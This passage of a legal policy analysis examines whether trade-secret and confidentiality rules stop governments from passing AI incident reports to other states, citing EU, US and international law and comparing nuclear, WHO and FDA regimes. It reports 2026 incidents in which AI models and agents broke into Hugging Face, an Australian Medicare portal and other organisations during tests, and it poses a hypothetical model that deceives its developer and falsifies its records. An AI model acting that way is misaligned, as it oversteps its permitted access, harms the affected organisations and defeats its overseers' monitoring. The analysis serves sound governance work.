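Whether trade-secret protection blocks a warning depends mostly on other laws. Under Article 3 of the Directive, a disclosure is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1 also preserves rules that let public authorities disclose information they hold about businesses. But according to the preamble, the Directive does not release authorities from their own duties of confidentiality. Article 4 makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of such a duty.

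If the AI Office meets the conditions in Article 78 of the AI Act, the Directive does not block the warning. If it breaches Article 78, the developer may also have a trade-secret claim. Article 1 of the Directive does not require a disclosure to be public. A developer could object that the preamble mentions only disclosures "to the public", which would exclude a private message to a Japanese ministry. However, it would be strange if an authority could publish a secret but not send it to one ministry in confidence.

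The Directive may even allow officials to share a trade secret despite the missing confidentiality arrangement. Article 78 protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Directive. One of those cases is disclosure to protect "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law", which surely includes protecting people from a runaway model. An official could therefore argue that Article 78 doesn't protect a trade secret that Japan needs in an emergency. Relying on this argument would be risky, because it would leave little purpose for the conditions on sharing trade secrets with third countries and would not lift the separate treaty duty of professional secrecy.

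US law has a similar structure but much harsher penalties. Under section 1831 of the federal criminal code, someone who sends a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, can go to prison for 15 years. But section 1833, in the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local governmental entity. Whether a warning to a foreign government is otherwise lawful depends mainly on the Trade Secrets Act for federal officials and on the sharing clauses for state officials.

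The same section protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention foreign officials, so an engineer who bypassed the company and wrote directly to the Japanese government could not rely on this protection.

### Do the world trade rules forbid it?

Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, has two rules on undisclosed information. The general rule uses the same three-part test as the Directive. It requires states to let companies prevent others from disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", such as by breaching a contract or a confidence. A government that warns another government about a danger is not engaged in a commercial practice, but the developer would have a better argument if the government broke a promise to it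 by giving the warning.

The rule on data submitted to governments covers only undisclosed test data that a company must submit to get approval to market a medicine or agricultural chemical containing a new chemical entity. It does not cover AI incident reports. A developer that argued for applying the rule by analogy would also have to accept its exception, which lets a government disclose the data "where necessary to protect the public".

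TRIPS also provides for governments to share confidential information with each other. When one member investigates a company from another member for abusive licensing, Article 40 requires the company's home state to cooperate, including by supplying non-public information, subject to its own law and an agreement to keep the information confidential. Article 40 does not concern AI, but it suggests that sharing secrets between governments is not improper in itself.

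### Would sharing destroy the secret?

A trade secret usually remains one when it is disclosed in confidence. The legal tests depend on whether the information is generally known in the relevant circles, and telling one more ministry doesn't make it generally known. Companies routinely share secrets with lawyers, suppliers and regulators in this way.

Whether a trade secret survives disclosure depends on whether the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Monsanto*, the Court explained that owners lose their property right if they disclose a secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". A written promise of confidentiality from the Japanese ministry would therefore do much to preserve the secret, while emailing the information without one would put it at risk.

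The weak point in trade-secret protection may be California's own law, which imposes no clear duty of secrecy on the officials who receive incident reports. A competitor could argue that the developer gave up its secret by filing the report. A court would probably disagree, because the law compelled the filing and the state invites developers to submit reports "confidentially". Even so, a prudent developer would mark the sensitive passages.

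A trade secret can lose its value even if it remains legally protected. If a foreign ministry quietly passed the report to a local AI company, the developer might have a good claim in that country's courts, but its competitor would still know how the monitoring system works. This risk is a sound reason to withhold the full report from a government with ties to a competitor, but it does not justify withholding a warning that contains no secrets.

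### When would the government have to pay?

*Monsanto* concerned another possible obstacle, the constitutional rule that the US government must pay for private property it takes for public use. Pesticide companies had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency before selling their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data and sued to stop the agency from disclosing the data or using them to assess competitors' products.

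The Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law had led the company to expect when it submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data designated as trade secrets | Yes |
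| After 30 September 1978 | Limited secrecy, with disclosure of most safety data | No, if the agency kept within those limits |

The Trade Secrets Act applied throughout, but the Court held that it was "not a guarantee of confidentiality". Justice O'Connor disagreed on that point because she thought a criminal ban on disclosure gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did.

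Under the majority's reasoning, a developer that files in New York would have a weak claim if "other governmental entities" includes foreign governments, because the RAISE Act warns developers that their reports may go to such entities. California doesn't warn developers about foreign recipients, but it doesn't explicitly guarantee secrecy either. The strongest claim would belong to a company that reported voluntarily after a federal agency promised in writing to keep its report within the US government, so a promise that encourages companies to report can also make their reports more expensive to share.

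Even a successful claim wouldn't necessarily stop the disclosure. The Court held that a company can't get an injunction against a taking "duly authorized by law" if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A court could still block a disclosure that no law authorises.

Governments have sometimes lost trade-secret cases. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. Publication would have permanently destroyed the recipes' secrecy. A report sent to one ministry under a promise of confidentiality does far less damage to a trade secret, and a short alert might do none.

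### Can a warning be useful without the secrets?

A warning can tell people what to do now and leave the explanation of why the incident happened to a causal investigation. Someone running an affected server in Japan can disconnect it and stop trusting its logs without learning how the developer trained the model or designed its monitoring.

The EU's reporting schedule reflects this difference. According to act legal, the developer's initial report covers the dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence and response, and recommends what the authorities should do. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it is due within five days, but the root cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If European authorities have to act before they know the root cause, Japanese authorities can too. The developer's recommendation may be the most useful item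 to pass on, because it is already advice on how to respond.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), similarly asks about root causes only in the final report. But it also asks for a description of the incident that includes "likely causality", so an early report may still contain trade secrets. The form has no box for marking an answer as a trade secret, so officials have to work out for themselves what to remove.

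The premise is more convincing for investigations. If Japan and the United States jointly investigated why the model began to deceive its developer, Japan's experts would need the details of the failed safeguards. A Japanese developer that used the same monitoring method would also want to know how it failed. A warning could still give that developer the practical lesson, such as keeping a copy of the logs that the model can't alter. Anything more would require consent or a legal basis for sharing the secret.

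The pattern that lets operators recognise the model falls between the two. It appears in the operators' own records, and the Directive lets a person discover a secret by studying an object in their possession. The pattern also has little commercial value unless it reveals how the developer's monitoring works. A developer that calls it a trade secret should have to explain what a competitor could gain from it.

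### Does the AI Act confuse secrecy with non-publication?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argued that the AI Act fails to separate public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can expose a secret to every competitor, while confidential disclosure reveals it only to a few officials who are legally forbidden to share it. If the Act treats the two alike, a company can cite the dangers of publication to withhold information from its own regulator.

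Gauci's criticism concerns regulators' access within the EU, but it is also relevant to sharing abroad. A rule that treated a confidential letter to the Japanese government as equivalent to publication would greatly exaggerate the risk of sending it.

The Act does distinguish confidential disclosure from publication. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office whether or not the report contains secrets, and Article 78 then protects what they send. The Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, confirms that information submitted under it receives this protection. The rule on third countries also concerns confidential disclosure, since authorities would not need a confidentiality arrangement for information they planned to publish. Gauci treats the words "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, but in Article 78 they limit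 what authorities may request.

His complaint that the Act has no procedure for disputed secrecy claims is harder to answer. But his remedy, giving companies 30 days to justify such claims, would be far too slow for a warning. He also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an EU Court of Justice case about a credit-scoring company that refused to explain an automated decision. By his account, the Court held that a supervisory authority or a court, not the company, must decide whether secrecy prevails. The case concerned an individual's rights under data-protection law, which a foreign government doesn't have. But it suggests that the AI Office needn't accept a company's trade-secret claim without examining it.

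### Would companies report less?

Even lawful sharing could be unwise if it made companies report less. A developer that expects its report to reach a foreign competitor has a reason to write as little as possible.

There is little evidence on whether fear of exposing intellectual property makes AI companies report fewer incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that this fear can lead to under-reporting. Its example is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without an inspection system, which is not closely comparable to a company reporting its own accident. The paper also gives a counterexample from European aviation, where reporting is compulsory but authorities remove identifying details and avoid punishing those who report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems allow anonymous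 or confidential reports to encourage reporting. Neither work measures how AI companies respond to different confidentiality rules, and California's reporting duty is less than a year old.

Confidentiality alone doesn't get companies to report incidents. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that organisations have little reason to tell outsiders about AI failures without a legal duty or incentive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that developers will keep sharing information only if the legal position is clear and they trust the institution that receives it. On that view, a published rule on foreign sharing might deter companies less than uncertainty about what officials will do.

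Where reporting is compulsory, fear of disclosure probably leads developers to report less detail. A Californian developer can't lawfully hide a reportable incident, but it can include only the minimum in its "short and plain statement." The fear might also affect whether it judges a deception serious enough to report. Voluntary reports to the federal government are easier to deter, because a company can choose not to send one.

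Congress addressed a similar fear in the pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*, which barred the agency from giving companies' data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. That restriction was aimed at competitors, who should be developers' main worry. It is less effective where a government and a competitor are hard to tell apart.

The deterrence argument is a good reason not to send full reports abroad routinely, but it applies only weakly to an anonymous two-sentence alert, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing.

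### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Some details are dangerous to share even though they aren't trade secrets. An unpatched flaw in a Japanese company's server software may have no commercial value to the AI developer, but it would be very useful to an attacker. A trade secret such as a cheaper method for training models would help a competitor but not someone trying to break into a server.

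*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as separate grounds on which developers may redact the safety documents they publish. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter also distinguished trade secrets from security risks when they urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions "while respecting trade secrets and being mindful of security risks".

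The distinction between trade secrets and software flaws matters because the remedies differ. A developer can consent to the release of its own trade secret, and money can compensate it for a loss, but it can't consent on behalf of everyone else whose systems an attacker might exploit. A promise of confidentiality protects a trade secret fairly well, but it offers little security if the government making the promise might use the information itself. However, a software flaw usually becomes less dangerous once people have fixed it, whereas a trade secret can stay valuable for decades.

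In the hypothetical case, the method the model used to falsify its records could raise both trade-secret and security concerns. If the developer consented, US officials could probably give Japan a full description under a promise of confidentiality. The same consent would remove the trade-secret objection to telling China, but not the security objection.

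## What happened when AI incidents crossed borders in 2026?

Confidentiality rules don't appear to have delayed any of the cross-border warnings about AI incidents that became public in 2026. The developers were American and no US law clearly required them to report, so American authorities had few reports to keep secret. Foreign organisations learned of the incidents from the developers, in one case months late. The EU's AI Office does hold confidential information about some of the incidents, but no other government is publicly known to have asked for it.

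### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, has an office in Paris, and serves developers worldwide, so a breach there could concern many governments. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage, which suggests that the direct victim got the details it needed.

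Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote that it was "aware of testing conducted by OpenAI" that had accessed Hugging Face. The agency didn't explain in its notice how it knew. OpenAI or the US government may have told it privately, but it could also have learned this from the announcement, which was already public.

OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside investigators examine the breach, as Fischer and Presta recount. A developer may publish its own secrets, so any government could read these documents. But they contain only what OpenAI agreed to release. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the voluntary investigations were limited and left important questions unanswered.

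California officials said that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, so the state had no report under SB 53 to share or withhold. The closed list of recipients in California's sharing clause therefore did not apply. The New York and Illinois reporting duties had not yet begun.

Other American authorities sought the information themselves. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Whatever OpenAI hands over will be evidence in an Alabama investigation, so California's reporting law won't determine whether Alabama may send it abroad. A foreign government that wants the facts of an AI incident may therefore have to ask a prosecutor, under different secrecy rules, even where the reporting law would have let a regulator share them.

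### What the AI Office knows

OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

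The disagreement matters little for onward sharing. If OpenAI's notice was voluntary, the company could argue that it falls outside the confidentiality rule in Article 55(3), which covers information that the AI Office obtains under that article. But the general duty of secrecy in Article 78 covers whatever officials obtain in their work, including voluntary notices. Either way, the AI Office would have needed a confidentiality arrangement or OpenAI's consent to forward the confidential parts to Australia, for example. It could probably have sent a short warning without them, though OpenAI had already made the incident public by then.

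In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the EU's rules. The requests to Anthropic concerned one of its models, which had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

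Nearly three months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission still wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. A regulator that doesn't know whether organisations in its own territory were affected can hardly tell a third country which of that country's organisations are in danger, even if the law gives it broad permission to share.

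By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc reports that it was preparing proceedings against both companies, and that these could begin in December or slip to January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta's statement that the AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach is therefore premature. The companies may have a good defence, since the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests.

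The replies to those requests, which fall under Article 78, may be the most valuable confidential documents any regulator holds about a 2026 incident. If Australia or Japan asked to read them, the lack of a confidentiality arrangement would be a real obstacle for the first time.

The AI Office can also know about an incident without receiving a formal report. After a separate incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed one, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The duty of secrecy that covers formal reports would also cover anything OpenAI told the office in confidence, but not facts from the press.

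### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a foreign government needing a warning. An OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table gives the main dates in Australian time. Most come from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. The dates of the notice to the Signals Directorate and the first request for details come from Guardian reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

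| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
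| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.

OpenAI didn't notice the breach for nearly eight weeks, so it couldn't report it. It found the activity only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. When the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face on 24 July, OpenAI still didn't know that one of its agents had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

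The next four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That explanation deserves some scepticism, since OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the delay to a secrecy law, and it would be hard to find one that prevented earlier sharing. The US Trade Secrets Act binds federal officials, not companies, and US export controls make an exception for responding to cyber incidents.

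OpenAI had a way to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles later said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

OpenAI instead emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about a day and a half after it arrived. They told the Australian Signals Directorate four days later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about four days after that. Australia's own procedures therefore caused more than a week of delay, though OpenAI could have avoided some of it by calling the Signals Directorate.

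Confidentiality aside, a warning from the US government would probably have travelled faster inside Australia than a company's email, because it would have gone to a national authority that knew how serious it was. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and the public accounts don't show that OpenAI told any American authority about the Medicare breach before it told Australia.

The email suggests that a warning can be useful without much detail. In five paragraphs, it named the affected page, outlined what the model had been able to do, and stated that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records or personal information. Services Australia used it to confirm the flaw a week before asking OpenAI for more detail. OpenAI didn't need to explain how it trains or monitors its models, which are the subjects most likely to involve trade secrets. This was an easy case because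 the flaw was in the recipient's own portal and its staff could test it. A server operator might need more help if a model had quietly copied itself onto the server.

### Australia's response

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the aftermath. It set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk and named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian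 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

The official inquiry criticised how the news arrived more than its content. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit an incident in which a company's model misbehaved during a test. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents.

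Albanese went further on 10 November, announcing "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia, including breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). A new regulator would oversee them (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026), and the government plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

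None of this is law yet. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If OpenAI found a similar breach now, these announcements would not oblige it to tell Australia, although staying silent again would do it much more political damage.

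If developers had to report incidents directly to Australia, foreign confidentiality rules would matter far less, at least for the first warning. OpenAI would have to notify the Australian government whether or not California's sharing clause covers Australia. This would work less well for a developer with no business in Australia, because a regulator there would struggle to fine it. A Chinese developer might also be unable to report on time if it had to wait for the Chinese government's approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law.

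Australia's handling of the documents shows that anything sent to a foreign government in writing may become public. Ministers released OpenAI's email, and on 23 November the Minister for Government Services tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence in parliament after a senator asked for it. In the correspondence, government staff worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An American official who had sent Australia a full incident report without a confidentiality arrangement could not have been sure that it would be kept out of the tabled documents. The technical content of OpenAI's five-paragraph email did the company little harm, though the email's tone was embarrassing.

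### The Gemini intrusions

Much less is public about the Google incident. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. They write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They don't name any government that Google or the laboratory notified, or say where the companies are based, so we can't tell from their account whether the incident crossed a border.

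The American state laws require frontier developers to report incidents, so an independent laboratory that only tests someone else's model would not have to file anything. The laboratory could know about an incident before Google did, and its contract with Google might forbid it to tell anyone else. Such a contract could delay a warning even if no official secrecy law applied, although there is no evidence that it did so here.

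### Who held the information?

The table compares the incidents. It uses "report" broadly, to include a voluntary notice.

| Incident | Who held a report or other details | Who needed them | Law on passing them abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the AI Office | Hugging Face, its users and their governments | EU AI Act, Article 78, for the AI Office's documents |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI; Services Australia from 10 September | The Australian government | No clear bar on OpenAI; Australian law for the government's copy |
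| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic and the AI Office | The three organisations and their governments | EU AI Act, Article 78, for the AI Office's documents |
| Gemini | Google, and presumably the outside laboratory | The three companies and their governments | Any contract between Google and the laboratory; no authority is on record as holding a report |

No government appears to have passed a report on any of these incidents to another. In the Medicare case, the simplest explanation is that no foreign authority seems to have had a report to share. For the two incidents before the AI Office, the law did restrict sharing, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts, so other governments had less reason to ask for the reports.

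The 2026 incidents were a poor test of whether confidentiality does harm, because the laws restrict what authorities do with reports, and the process usually broke down before an authority had one. Fischer and Presta judge that none of the year's breakouts has clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if California's definition had covered it, the 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. California's Office of Emergency Services would then have held a report about a break-in at a foreign government's website, but it probably could not have sent the full report to Australia. It could have forwarded the report to the federal government or written Australia a short warning, but no rule would have required either, and the reporting form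 would not have included a question about which country was affected. Confidentiality would have mattered, but less than the lack of any duty to warn.

### Could governments have warned each other in secret?

Governments may have warned each other without any public record. The Australian Signals Directorate routinely exchanges secret information with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. If one of those agencies had warned the directorate about OpenAI's agents, nobody would have announced it.

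Some evidence suggests that no useful private warning about Medicare came before OpenAI's email. Services Australia's staff began checking the portal only after they read the email, and the directorate would presumably have alerted them sooner if it had known which system was affected. This evidence covers only the period before 10 September, so it doesn't show whether Australia warned its partners about similar agents afterwards, or whether they told Australia about their own incidents.

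The sample is also biased towards incidents in which secrecy failed or never applied. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers, and the companies that the developers' agents had breached. A developer might report an incident in confidence, and a duty of secrecy might then stop the authority from telling an affected state. Such a case would show confidentiality blocking a warning, but it would be missing from the sample.

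The known cases were also politically easy. The one government that clearly needed a warning was a close American ally, and nobody had reported a death or injury. None of the cases required an American official to decide whether to tell China that an American model was on Chinese servers.

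## How do other fields pass confidential reports across borders?

In nuclear safety and public health, governments send each other short emergency alerts that contain few secrets. Drug and securities regulators exchange confidential files, but only where domestic law allows it and the recipient has promised in writing to protect them. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents is an alert system, while Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act follows the regulators' approach.

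Alerts would work fairly well for AI, even between rivals, although a government can hide a runaway model more easily than a radioactive cloud. Exchanges between regulators could work for AI among allies, but they would be difficult with a rival or when the cause of an incident is itself a commercial secret.

### The nuclear accident convention

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. In September 1986, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents.

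The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to give notice when radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to escape, from a listed facility or activity. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government therefore has to give notice before anyone abroad is hurt, whereas the American state laws on AI mostly require reports only after harm has happened.

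The list covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites and transport, but not nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, states "may notify" under Article 3 but don't have to.

Article 2 requires a government to send two messages. The first goes "forthwith" to the IAEA and to every state that the release may physically affect, and gives the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The second follows "promptly" with whatever the government knows that could help those states limit the consequences. Article 5 lists what the second message must contain, including the facility involved, the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and the protective measures taken. The government has to send only the information it has at the time, but must then send updates.

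The item on the cause covers the "assumed or established cause" and the accident's likely development "relevant to the transboundary release". If that last phrase limits the cause as well as the development, a government must explain why radiation is escaping but need not disclose every detail of the reactor's design.

Under Article 5(3), recipients may use the second message "without restriction, except when such information is provided in confidence". The exception doesn't apply to the first message, so a government can't restrict the use of the basic alert. A government must still send an item that a company considers secret, but it can mark the item as confidential.

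The convention doesn't specify what a recipient of confidential information must do. It gives the originator no control over further sharing, and Article 4 requires the IAEA to give the details to any party, IAEA member or relevant international organisation that asks, with no stated exception for confidential details. The sensible reading is that the restriction still applies after the information is passed on, but a reactor company would have little to rely on if a recipient ignored it.

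### A radioactive cloud that no government reported

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked European governments about the source, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident at the plant.

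Even if Mayak was the source, Russia did not clearly breach the convention. A reprocessing plant is a covered facility, but the concentrations that reached other countries were too low to endanger anyone. Russia could therefore argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. A critic could reply that the duty to notify also covers releases that "may" have such significance, and that nobody at the plant could have known at the outset how far the cloud would travel. The government of the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the duty applies, and states can opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice under the convention.

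The affected countries at least knew that something had happened, because anyone with a detector can pick up radiation. Services Australia had no comparable way to detect the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal, and found out only when OpenAI wrote to it. A government that kept quiet about a runaway model would be much less likely to be found out than one that kept quiet about a reactor accident.

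### Notifying the World Health Organization

The 197 parties to the *International Health Regulations (2005)* send alerts through an intermediary, the World Health Organization (WHO). Article 6 gives a government 24 hours to notify the WHO of any event on its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern".

A government has 24 hours to notify the WHO after it assesses an event, not after the first case. Officials assess most events by answering four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two is yes. In the UK, the health department has to approve the notice before it goes out, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications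 protocol*.

The government must then keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths where possible. If the government isn't yet sure whether an event is notifiable, Article 8 encourages it to consult the WHO.

Article 9 lets the WHO act on reports from sources other than the affected government, such as doctors and the press, but it must then ask that government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and to supply the information it has. Other governments must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a risk outside their own territory. A comparable rule for AI would let Japan report an American model it had found on Japanese servers, even if the United States had given no warning.

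### What the WHO may tell other governments

A notice to the WHO is not a notice to the world. Article 11 lets the WHO use it to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but the WHO may not make the information "generally available to other States Parties" until at least one of these conditions exists:

- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders.
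- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls.

The affected government can agree to earlier sharing. Otherwise, the WHO must consult it before passing anything on but doesn't need its consent, so the government doesn't have full originator control. The WHO then sends the information to all parties "in confidence". It may also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

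These restrictions cover notices under Article 6, consultations under Article 8 and reports about risks abroad. They don't cover the replies a government gives under Article 10, when the WHO has heard of an outbreak from another source and asks about it. A government that waits for the WHO's questions therefore gets less confidentiality under that wording than one that reports first, though it could argue that its reply was a late notice.

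Amendments adopted in June 2024 and in force since 19 September 2025 made two small changes in favour of openness. If a government refuses the WHO's offer to collaborate and the risk is grave enough, the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other governments; the earlier text said "may". Under Article 8, governments now "should" consult about uncertain events. Neither change creates a firm duty. The conditions in Article 11 are the same in substance, except that they now mention a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert.

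Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, including the United States, appear to have had political reasons, mostly the fear that the WHO would interfere with national sovereignty. An international body with the power to release a state's AI incident reports would probably meet the same objection.

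### The first weeks of COVID-19

China at best partly complied with the International Health Regulations in its early handling of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. China had not notified the WHO. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in Article 10. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

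Establishing that China broke the duty to notify is harder, because the deadline runs from an assessment that only Chinese officials could make. Details about the virus came more slowly than the alert. Chinese laboratories had sequenced it in the first days of January, but nobody published a sequence until 11 January, and other countries needed one to develop their own tests. In an AI incident, the corresponding detail might be the pattern operators need to find the model in their records.

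Besides secrecy, the risk of travel or trade restrictions also gives governments a reason to delay reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that warned others about an AI model built by a domestic company could likewise expect some countries to ban that company's products.

### How the US drug regulator shares company information

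The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds test results, inspection reports and manufacturing details that drug companies keep from their competitors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015) normally gives a foreign official the same status as "any member of the public", so the FDA can share only what it would give anyone. California's public-records law has the same effect if a court reads its definition of the public literally.

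The regulation then allows an exception for confidential commercial information. The exchange works in four steps:

1. The foreign agency must perform "counterpart functions" to the FDA's, and the exchange must be part of cooperation in regulation or law enforcement.
2. The agency sends a written statement showing that its own law lets it keep the information from the public. It also commits in writing not to disclose anything without the company's written permission or the FDA's written confirmation that the information is no longer confidential.
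3. The head of the FDA or a delegate finds a reason for sharing. The company's consent is one. Without it, the official can find that sharing would serve public health because the foreign government would learn about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation.
4. The FDA sends the information. The regulation provides that this doesn't oblige the agency to release the same records to everyone else.

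The FDA doesn't need a company's permission to share the company's commercial information with a foreign agency if the public-health ground applies. But the foreign agency needs the company's permission, or the FDA's confirmation, before making the information public. No equivalent rule exists for AI incident reports.

*Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (2000) extended the FDA's regulation to international organisations that promote public health or help to harmonise standards. The FDA has since made a mutual confidentiality arrangement with the WHO, which it publishes. The AI Act's sharing clause has no such extension.

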